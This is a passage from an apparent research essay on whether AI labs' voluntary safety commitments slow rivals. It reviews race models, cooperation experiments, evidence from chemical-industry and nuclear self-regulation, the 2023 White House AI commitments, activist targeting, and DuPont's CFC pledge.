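When one lab slows down, its rivals may either slow down or speed up. Each rival now has a better chance at the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But the rivals are also in a closer contest with each other, which makes speed more valuable. If the first lab slows down slightly, rivals slow down too if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps regardless, where *N* is the number of labs, and speed up if it is less. That threshold is 3 with three labs, 8 with four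 and 15 with five. The main example has three labs and a prize of 3, exactly at the threshold, so rivals would not react to a slight slowdown.

Labs also race faster when safety improves. If safety research became 25 percent more productive at every lab and the labs' speed did not change, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. For this and larger improvements, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. A lab that shares its safety discoveries should probably expect its rivals to use part of the benefit to go faster.

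Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety has a similar effect. The labs put the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 percent. The paper therefore predicts that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety procedures but not speed, will not slow the race.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper also assumes the strength of the contest, setting it at whatever level makes labs race at 50 percent. The model leaves out what customers pay during the race, which would reduce the careful lab's losses if its older models kept selling. A common rule may also be hard to reach, partly because labs that try to coordinate could face antitrust scrutiny, as Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration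 to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

### Rivals that can watch and respond

Real labs can change speed when they see what others are doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this continuously. Each firm can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety advances steadily at a slower pace. The risk of disaster begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

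The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the two firms cannot sustain joint restraint, because either would gain by racing. If it is high, they cannot keep racing constantly, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. In between, either racing or restraint can last, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

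Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle range. A leader that is exactly level with safety, and slightly ahead of its rival, gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it keeps racing. If it slows down and the rival catches up and keeps racing, it gets 0.3396. If the rival catches up and then slows down too, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. Because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, slowing down is worthwhile if the rival is more than about 17% likely to slow down too. Different assumptions about profits and danger would change that figure.

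In the middle range, each firm holds back because it knows that racing would make the other race too. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress until they deploy a model. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and in part of the middle range restraint breaks down once this delay is long enough. A lab that promised to go slowly whatever its rivals did would be in much the same position as one that never noticed them cheating. Its rivals could profit by racing, whereas a promise to go slowly only as long as they did would deter them.

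Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about commitment. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the industry spends more on speed as the number of firms grows. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, competitors should slow down if one firm convincingly commits to slower and safer development, and all of them can end up better off. Competitors probably slow down because a slower rival makes speed less urgent. The paper's abstract makes the slightly weaker claim that commitment devices can improve welfare "in some environments".

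In the same model, once there are enough firms, they keep racing even when they expect success to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

| Model | What rivals do | What produces this result |
|---|---|---|
| Hoel | Cancel part of the effort | One country's cuts make further cuts less valuable to the others |
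| Armstrong and colleagues | Overtake a leader that promises more safety than its lead allows | Only one team wins, and teams can see each other's capabilities |
| Han and colleagues | Keep promises made by both sides | Developers can punish cheats cheaply |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Slow down partway, or speed up if the prize is small | Labs share the catastrophe but compete for the prize |
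| Fudenberg and Koh | Join in or keep racing, depending on expectations | Firms see and answer each other's moves |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Slow down | Speed and safety draw on the same limited resources |

Racing is tempting only if coming second is much worse than coming first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15 percent chance of disaster. If *W* is 0.1, coming second safely is worth 0.9, which is better than certain victory with that risk, so a country has no reason to race against a rival that has paused. If *W* is 0.6, coming second is worth only 0.4, and racing may be the better choice.

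In the model with three labs, a bigger prize makes all of them race harder to begin with, but it also makes the others more likely to slow down when one does.

**Shared harm** makes rivals cautious only if their caution reduces the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyzes two developers deciding when to launch, where a catastrophe would hurt both equally no matter who caused it. The size of the catastrophe then has no effect on when they launch. Suppose your rival will launch a system with a 10 percent chance of disaster if you don't launch an equally risky one first. Waiting leaves the risk at 10 percent, so whether the disaster would be moderate or total doesn't affect your decision. In the models where shared harm does restrain rivals, each lab's speed adds to the danger, so a lab that slows down reduces it. Labs probably differ on which description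 fits them. A lab that thinks a careless rival will build the same system anyway has little reason to slow down when another lab does.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's capability increases the danger, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, seeing a rival's progress makes restraint easier. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use the information only to judge how much risk they need to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond later, which lets them also use it to detect cheating. A lab that publishes test results gives rivals information they can use for both purposes, and the benefit depends on whether those rivals are able and willing to adjust.

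**The size of the lead** limits what a lab can safely promise when there is a single winner. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied deals in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up one line of work in return. They found that when the rewards for being first are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Leads also change faster than policies do. A lab that promises a three-month pause when it is a year ahead might be only a month ahead when the time comes to pause.

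## Experiments on cooperating first and on breaking promises

Race models assume that rivals choose their best response, but real people sometimes don't. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested how people treat an opponent who always cooperates. They usually use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both refuse than if both cooperate.

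### Opponents who always cooperate

For *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, Keiffer and Deutsch recruited 192 people from a teachers' college and an actors' union in New York. The participants thought they were playing each other, but for most of the session they faced one of three programs. One program always cooperated and another never did. The third cooperated first and then copied the participant's last move, a strategy known as tit for tat.

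If both sides cooperated, each gained 10 cents, and if both refused, each lost 10. If only one cooperated, that player lost 20 cents and the other gained 20. The table gives the average number of rounds, out of 30, in which participants cooperated.

| Version of the game | Program always cooperates | Program copies last move | Program never cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two individuals | 17.2 | 21.7 | 8.0 |
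| Two groups of three | 10.3 | 19.0 | 3.2 |
| Two individuals, with the harm to the other player made obvious | 26.2 | 13.5 | 9.5 |

In the basic game, individuals who played each other cooperated in only about 12 rounds, so the program that always cooperated got better treatment than an ordinary opponent. But at these rates it would lose about 85 cents over 30 rounds, while the participant would gain about $4.28. The copying program can never finish more than 40 cents behind, because it answers each refusal to cooperate by refusing in the next round.

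Individual results varied widely around the averages. Against the program that always cooperated, one person cooperated in only one round and another in all 30. Keiffer and Deutsch's explanation is that such an opponent rewards whatever you are already doing, so you have no reason to change.

The three-person groups are perhaps the closest match to companies, since their members had to agree on each move. They cooperated with the program that always cooperated in an average of three of the first five rounds but only one of the last five. They seem to have learned that the program would not retaliate if they defected. The overall difference between groups and individuals was not statistically significant.

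The last row of the table shows how much presentation affected cooperation. The payoffs were the same as in the basic game, but refusing was presented as taking 20 cents for oneself and costing the other player 30. Three of the six people who faced the program that always cooperated never refused. Keiffer and Deutsch suspected that people didn't want to look greedy, but had no data to confirm it. Two other ways of presenting the same payoffs instead reduced cooperation with that program, to 5.7 and 8.5 rounds.

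Each of these averages comes from only six individuals or groups, because Keiffer and Deutsch used just the first 30 rounds of each session so that one opponent wouldn't influence play against the next. The stakes were also tiny, and nobody could go out of business. But the general result is better supported than the individual averages. Keiffer and Deutsch cite several earlier studies, including a 1965 experiment by Shure, Meeker and Hansford on pacifist strategies in bargaining, as evidence that selfish or competitive people exploit an opponent who cooperates unconditionally.

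Reychler (1979), in *The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution*, looked for conditions that protect a pacifist player. Opponents were less violent and exploitative when they were well informed about the pacifist's intentions and when they had to justify their behavior afterwards. A rival lab that has to explain its safety decisions to a regulator is in a somewhat similar position. But the two strongest influences were participants' image of the pacifist and cues about how they were expected to behave, so some of them may have been gentle because they thought the experimenter wanted it.

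### Matching what the other side does

The payoffs in Keiffer and Deutsch's basic game show why copying works. Cooperating always costs you 10 cents in the current round, and your opponent's cooperation is worth 30 cents to you. Suppose your opponent copies your last move with probability *p* and otherwise does the opposite. Cooperating now raises the chance that your opponent will cooperate in the next round by 2*p* − 1. You gain overall if 30(2*p* − 1) is more than 10, which means *p* must be above two thirds. If your opponent always cooperates, your choice has no effect on the next round, and you gain 10 cents every time you refuse to cooperate.

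A conditional commitment therefore needs fairly good, though not perfect, monitoring. With these payoffs, if a lab responded correctly to its rival's safety work only 60 percent of the time, the rival would do better to cut corners.

The best strategy also depends on what the opponent wants. According to a review by Pruitt, Crocker and Hanes in *Influence Strategies*, matching works best on people who want to maximize their own earnings. It is counterproductive with people who also care about the other player; they cooperate more with someone who always cooperates. It has little effect on people who mainly want to beat the other player, since mutual cooperation doesn't interest them. A lab that wants a good return might therefore respond to a conditional promise, while one determined to be first might not.

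Matching the other player's move works better for the player who moves second, because the other player can't exploit a cooperative first move. A lab that makes an unconditional promise before its rivals act gives up this advantage.

In one negotiation experiment in the review, people conceded most to an opponent who matched their concessions, somewhat less to one who conceded at every opportunity, and least to one who never conceded. In another, people had only seen their opponent deal with someone else before their own negotiation began. They also conceded more to an opponent who had matched concessions, and saw that opponent as stronger than one who always gave way and fairer than one who rarely did. A lab's conduct toward one competitor could presumably affect how others treat the lab.

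A serious weakness of strict matching is that a single refusal can start a long run of retaliation. Pruitt and colleagues describe a slower version that produced more cooperation. The player retaliated 60 percent of the time after a first refusal, 80 percent after a second and always after a third, and was equally slow to resume cooperating. A player who was slow to retaliate but quick to forgive did badly, because opponents could exploit the delay and then win forgiveness with one cooperative move.

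Some unconditional cooperation at the start can also help. In one experiment, matching worked better after a period of unconditional cooperation, and the effect grew with the length of that period, up to the ten rounds tested. In *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, Patchen (1987) reviewed laboratory studies and studies of relations between countries, and concluded that general reciprocity usually won cooperation when a player combined it with unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition.

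### Concessions that invite a reply

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in the 1960s that one side in the Cold War could reduce tension through a series of unilateral concessions. That side would vary the concessions to avoid weakening itself too much in any one area, and invite the other side to respond to each. It would continue for a while without a response, but retaliate if the other side took advantage.

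*Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981) tested announcements of cooperation in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. The 48 participants faced a simulated opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After round ten, some participants received a handwritten note promising cooperation if they cooperated too, some received a note promising it unconditionally, and the rest received no note. Pruitt and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people reciprocate more when the other side explains a concession as an attempt at mutual cooperation.

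Their review also found that people were more likely to return a concession from a stronger party than from a weaker one. People returned more when the other party had given up more, and when they expected to deal with them again. Power and sacrifice probably matter because they make generosity look sincere, which is similar to Spence's point about signals. On this evidence, a leading lab that delays an important model is more likely to get a response than a struggling lab that delays a minor one. But Pruitt and colleagues judged the evidence for several parts of Osgood's plan "not substantial", including the advice to continue without a response. Their real-world examples, such as Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's trip to Jerusalem in 1977, came after conflicts that had already done serious harm to both sides.

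*Resource Transfers Reduce but Do Not Eliminate Conflict* (Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on concessions that also strengthen the opponent. An attacker and a defender each received 30 units a round for 15 rounds. If the attacker spent more on attack than the defender spent on defense, the attacker took everything the defender had left. In 36 of the 72 pairs, the defender could first give the attacker some units.

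These defenders gave attackers a gift in about a fifth of rounds, and the average gift was nearly 9 units. They then spent less on defense, apparently because they expected attackers to hold back, but on average attackers did not. Attackers won 48 percent of the rounds with a gift and 31 percent of those without one. Defenders earned about 6 units in rounds with a gift, compared with about 11 in the others. Of the 23 attackers who received gifts, 12 spent more on attack in those rounds and 11 spent less.

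Defenders chose when to give, so the rounds with gifts may have differed in other ways. Pairs in which the defender could give gifts also spent less on conflict overall than pairs without that option. Both sides earned more, although attackers gained most of the benefit.

In a second experiment, 85 attackers said what they would spend after gifts of different sizes. They averaged 10.6 units with no gift, 11.8 after a gift of 5 and 11.3 after a gift of 10. The average fell steeply for gifts of 15 or more, at least partly because a defender who had given that much away had little left for defense. Selfish attackers spent more than generous ones, especially after small gifts. When a lab turns away a group of customers, the lost revenue may similarly go to a rival that uses it to compete. But much of the damage in these experiments came from defenders reducing their defenses too soon, which a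 lab can avoid.

### Leading by example

Economists study leadership with public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a shared pot. The experimenter increases the total and divides it equally, so the group does best if everyone gives, but each person earns more by giving nothing. In the leadership version, one person contributes first and the others see the amount before they decide.

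In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006) found that groups contributed more when they had a leader, especially one who could exclude people from the group. In these games, followers generally give more when the leader gives more, but they give less than the leader.

An invented example shows what this can cost the leader. Suppose four people have $20 each, and every dollar put in the pot pays 40 cents to each of them. Without a leader, each puts in $8 and finishes with $24.80. If a leader puts in all $20 and the others respond with $12 each, the followers finish with $30.40 and the leader with $22.40. The group earns more in total, but the leader earns $2.40 less than without leading. If the followers had put in $18 each, the leader would have finished with $29.60, so whether the leader gains depends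 on how much the followers contribute.

Yu and Kocher (2020) list several studies in which leading by example increased contributions, but also some in which the effect was weak or statistically insignificant, including one by Gächter and Renner. AI labs mostly lack the power to exclude competitors. A lab can leave careless competitors out of a joint research project, but it can't remove them from the market. A government or a large customer could do more by buying only from labs that meet the leader's standard.

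### How people judge a broken promise

The games above concern how rivals respond to a lab that keeps its promise. Survey experiments can help show how the public reacts to a broken promise. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used experiments in public opinion surveys and found that, across a wide range of conditions, people penalize leaders who threaten other countries and then back down.

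For a lab, the equivalent question is whether people judge it more harshly for releasing a model after promising to pause than for releasing it without having made a promise. Suppose customers would rate a lab at 70 out of 100 if it paused, 55 if it released the model without ever having promised to pause, and 45 if it released the model after promising not to. The lab that broke its promise loses 25 points, 15 for releasing the model and 10 for breaking the promise. The promise therefore adds only 10 points to the lab's incentive to pause and to the damage its critics can exploit if it doesn't.

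Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies*, used a survey experiment on broken trade agreements to test whether people care more about the inconsistency or the policy itself. Bearce and Cook (2015) described the results of several such studies, including Tomz's and a later version of Chaudoin's, as "somewhat mixed". Applying these results to AI labs adds uncertainty, because survey respondents lose nothing by disapproving of a leader, while a business customer who wants to punish a lab may have to rebuild its software around another model.

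Even a large penalty for breaking a promise may not make anyone keep it if the penalty for keeping it is larger. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, object that Tomz showed that audience costs exist but did not compare them with the costs of going to war. Their two survey experiments, on representative samples, therefore measured approval of the president after every outcome of a crisis, including war. Similarly, a lab's customers may resent a long wait for a better model as well as a broken promise. If breaking the promise would drive away 10 percent of them and keeping it would drive away 20 percent, the lab would have a reason to break it, since it would lose fewer customers.

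## Statistical studies of voluntary safety programs

The American chemical industry allows a test of whether companies keep promises that cost them serious money, which laboratory games cannot show. Its trade association launched a voluntary safety program, Responsible Care, in 1989, and the Environmental Protection Agency had been collecting figures on toxic releases from individual plants since 1987. Researchers could therefore compare companies that joined with companies that didn't.

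Responsible Care was a joint promise whose members shared one reputation, so a careless member could benefit from the others' efforts. A lab's unilateral commitment differs because it covers only that lab, although rivals can still copy its wording.

### A promise without sanctions

In the 1980s, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, write that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the big firms concluded that they could do little by acting alone.

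The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets for cutting pollution. Firms also graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades. The association had never expelled a firm for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

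King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

Larger and better-known firms were more likely to join, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Dirtier firms were also more likely to join. About 8.6 percent of firms belonged in 1990. Starting from that average, King and Lenox's estimates imply that a firm whose plants were one standard deviation dirtier than similar plants had about a 12 percent chance of belonging, and a firm in a sector one standard deviation dirtier than average had about a 20 percent chance.

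Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the annual rate at which firms cut their toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned critics' attention toward the firms outside it. The whole industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period, so anyone who looked only at members could easily have credited the program with an industry-wide trend.

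The evidence that members did worse is fragile. When King and Lenox compared firms with their own earlier records, the difference in relative improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. With that method, the estimate depends only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying the program did harm, though more confident that it had not helped.

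Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used more data, covering 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Their main concern was that firms choose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may differ from non-members in ways that also affect pollution. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates their solution with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper because Dow is already doing part of what members are asked to do. But that pressure does not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If plants like the one in Louisiana are dirtier or cleaner than similar plants elsewhere, their owner's membership is the likely reason. The method would fail if Dow copied the cleaner technology from the New Jersey plant to the Louisiana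 one.

On average, members' plants polluted 15.9 percent more than equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership offset between three and four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the working paper, which had a smaller sample, most versions of the analysis showed no clear difference, and a few showed members emitting 7 to 9 percent more toxic air pollution per employee. Neither study found that the program reduced pollution on average.

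In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that the program improved members' safety. This result is more favorable than their finding on emissions, perhaps because an accident damages the company's own equipment and gets into the newspapers, while a few extra tons of emissions usually do neither. By the same logic, a lab has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its models, whether or not it has promised to.

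### Who gained from the chemical industry's promise

King and Lenox offer two explanations for the program's failure to cut pollution. Firms with poor records may have joined to hide among better ones. Others may have joined sincerely and then relaxed their efforts, because membership eased the pressure on them and nobody was checking. In both cases, a firm could point to its membership after an accident or in a lawsuit as proof that it had followed accepted practice.

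The careless members benefited from the good reputation that the careful members had earned. This resembles exploitation, except that the exploiters belonged to the agreement and relied on a shared label. Other companies can't join Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but they have published similar frameworks, and an outsider may struggle to tell which of them do the expensive work. A careless lab can take some of the credit by copying the document without doing the work, and the first lab cannot stop it.

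The study of who joined also gives a reason for caution in comparing AI labs. If the labs under the most suspicion are the most willing to make promises, a simple comparison of labs with and without promises will make promises look harmful even when they have no effect. The same selection occurs between industries. Jennifer Nash writes that trade associations adopted environmental codes in industries that the public and government considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

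### When a regulator stands behind the promise

American nuclear operators also regulate themselves, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, a book on nuclear safety after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, who summarize the book, point out that INPO's circumstances were very different from Responsible Care's. Fewer companies took part, and government regulation limited competition among them, so a careful operator had less to fear from a cheaper rival.

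INPO could also call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of an operator. The commission could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Operators that ignored their peers therefore risked a much heavier penalty than the uncomfortable meeting a chemical company faced for ignoring Responsible Care.

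Rees's judgment rests on a case history with no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost all firms tend to adopt a program at the same time, so researchers have no nonmembers to compare with the members. Researchers studying frontier AI face the same problem.

Responsible Care later became more like INPO. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to Lenox's criticism by saying the program had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore limit their warning to programs that resemble Responsible Care before 2002. King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation,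 and on impartial checks.

These lessons apply fairly directly to a single lab. If nobody outside the lab can check its promise, it can cut corners, and customers who know this will give it little credit even when it keeps the promise. But INPO's promise was believable because the commission could close a plant, and a lab cannot give itself a regulator with that power.

### The 2023 White House commitments

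In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the files needed to copy a model) and publishing safety information. There was no penalty for ignoring them and no system for monitoring progress.

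*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76 percent of the time and settled their disagreements by discussing them with their coauthors.

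The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73, while Apple scored 13. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. The forum's members are mostly the largest developers, which have more staff to write safety documents and more reason to publish them, so the gap does not show that membership made companies more careful.

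Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, so even if the other five had all scored two thirds, the average would have been under 21 percent. The second-lowest average was 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

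A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Some high scores are equally uninformative. The average for labeling AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no such models automatically got full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undercut it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

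Researchers also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything. That would require knowing what the companies were doing before they signed and what they would have done without signing. Every company reported what its models could do, for example, but such reports are also good advertising, so companies might have published them anyway.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how an AI vendor can have good safety paperwork but provide weak protection. The vendor must document its safety work well enough to satisfy buyers, but it can be penalized for harm only if someone finds evidence. It therefore documents only as much as buyers require and reduces the danger only as far as the risk of being caught makes worthwhile. In the paper's example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing, 37 percent when buyers find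 it hard to switch vendors, and 27 percent when switching is easier. Adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that when a lab's customers can't easily leave, an outside auditor would be more useful than a longer policy document.

### Whether responsible companies attract more pressure

In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell (2015) studied data on corporate boycotts and found that companies that had worked to build a responsible image were more likely to become targets. They argue that such an image raises expectations, so people notice when the company falls short, and that activists get more publicity by attacking a respected company.

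In a review for Jotwell, Sharon Gilad explains that King and McDonnell measured responsibility partly by counting a company's announcements of good works in the six months before a boycott. She finds the result for general reputation unsurprising, since activists are known to prefer to target prominent companies, but is more troubled by the result for announcements. She suggests that the announcements may be a poor guide to conduct and that activists may recognize this. Alternatively, companies may publicize their good works when they expect trouble, in which case the announcements would precede boycotts without causing them.

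*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) models how an activist chooses a target. The activist demands a change, promises a reward if the company agrees and threatens harm if it refuses. Some companies will give in if the offer is good enough, and others never will. The activist knows only the probability that a company is the kind that might give in.

The table works through an example using the formulas in *Baron Diermeier (2006)* (2016), a set of online notes on a draft of the paper. It assumes that the change is worth 1 to the activist and that every cost term equals 1.

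| Chance that the company is the yielding kind | Extra change demanded | Harm threatened | Activist's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 50 percent | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 80 percent | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The activist has to carry out a threat only when the company refuses, so it can make a much bigger threat, and therefore a bigger demand, when the company will probably give in. Between the second row and the third, the chance of success rises by a little over half, but the activist's expected gain quadruples.

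Improving voluntarily in advance may not protect a company from an activist's campaign. The activist's final demand starts from whatever the company already does, so better conduct raises the demand. Voluntary improvement can prevent a campaign only if the activist can credibly promise to demand nothing more, or if the improvement leads the activist to target someone else. This is close to the ratchet effect, with an activist in place of the regulator.

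In the model, companies also have a reason to look stubborn, and a safety promise can make a lab look either stubborn or compliant. Critics learn that criticism works if a lab adopts a pause trigger in response to it, while officials learn that threats may not work if the lab refuses to drop a usage restriction under threat. The same lab could reasonably look compliant to safety campaigners and stubborn to a defense ministry, and so attract more demands from the campaigners and fewer from the ministry.

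Resisting activists may not protect a company either. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017), in *Taking Aim*, argue that activists most often target the companies that have been the most receptive or the most resistant, and leave those in the middle alone. They set out to test this on 300 large firms over fifteen years. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* predicts from theory that an activist choosing between companies in different industries will tend to pick the one with the weaker reputation, or the one that cares more about its reputation.

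These studies apply to AI labs better than the pollution research in one respect, because they are about individual companies, but worse in another, because activists and governments exert pressure differently. A boycott needs public sympathy, and activists gain from attacking a famous name. A government can threaten a lab in private and has legal powers that activists lack. Its officials may also care much more about what the lab refuses to do than about its image.

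### Promises that keep regulators away

Voluntary action can also reduce pressure for regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict new regulations, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

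A promise by one lab should therefore provide less protection from new laws than a joint promise, and rivals share whatever protection it provides without contributing to it. This free riding does not necessarily hurt the lab that made the promise, but that lab bears a burden its rivals avoid.

Whether a company benefits from being able to regulate itself can depend on whether there is a public regulator. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company that can end a boycott by regulating itself. Without a public regulator, this option leaves the company worse off, because activists keep up a costly boycott in the hope that it will give in. Schelling makes a similar point about the secret ballot, which protects voters from pressure because they cannot prove how they voted. With a regulator, the option helps the company because it can regulate itself to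 avoid stricter public rules. On this account, a lab's safety promises should be more useful to it in a country where legislation is a real possibility than in one where only campaigners are paying attention.

A lab may not want to forestall regulation. Anthropic, for example, has counted laws that require safety frameworks as a success. For such a lab, Malhotra and colleagues' result suggests a risk that a modest program could persuade officials that legislation is unnecessary if every major company joined. The White House accord of September 2026 comes close to being such a program.

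## Companies outside frontier AI that bound themselves in public

Case histories of single companies preserve the order of events, which averages over thousands of chemical plants do not. That order matters for deciding whether a promise caused the pressure that followed it. DuPont, Smith & Wesson, Apple and Google all bound themselves in public, and all four came under pressure from governments, customers or staff, though not always because of the promise.

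### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont owned more than half of American capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. It pledged to stop making them "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

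The pledge had no downside for DuPont at first. The company was asking Congress to wait two or three years for clearer science, and promising to respect that science presumably made Congress more likely to agree. DuPont could also judge for itself which research was credible and which threats were significant. In the early 1980s, new reports lowered the expected loss of ozone from 10–15 percent to 2–4 percent, and the company stopped paying for research on substitutes.

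In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont came out in favor of international limits on CFCs in September 1986. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000.

Three US senators then invoked the pledge in February 1988 and asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, an online timeline. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, refused on March 4. In his letter, quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace case study, he reaffirmed the 1975 commitment but denied that the evidence pointed "to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Three weeks later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

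In those three weeks, a scientific panel had reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. DuPont could hardly dismiss the finding, because one of its own scientists sat on the panel. Its managers took less than a week to decide. They had other motives too. One vice-president wanted DuPont to get most of the credit, and argued that other producers would announce their withdrawal first if DuPont did nothing.

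The pledge gave the senators something to quote, but most of the pressure on DuPont came from elsewhere. The Environmental Protection Agency formally found in 1980 that CFCs were a danger. When it failed to act, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued and won a settlement that required the agency to decide by 1986 what to do about domestic production, as NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts. Neither the finding nor the lawsuit depended on anything DuPont had promised.

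Keeping the pledge probably didn't hurt DuPont much either, because by 1988 CFCs had become a poor business. The company had been giving its large customers steep discounts since the late 1970s. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few companies had the engineering skill to make them. If substitutes replaced only 40 percent of the old volume at five times the old price, revenue would double, although costs would rise too. Customers would not pay such prices while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict the old chemicals everywhere.

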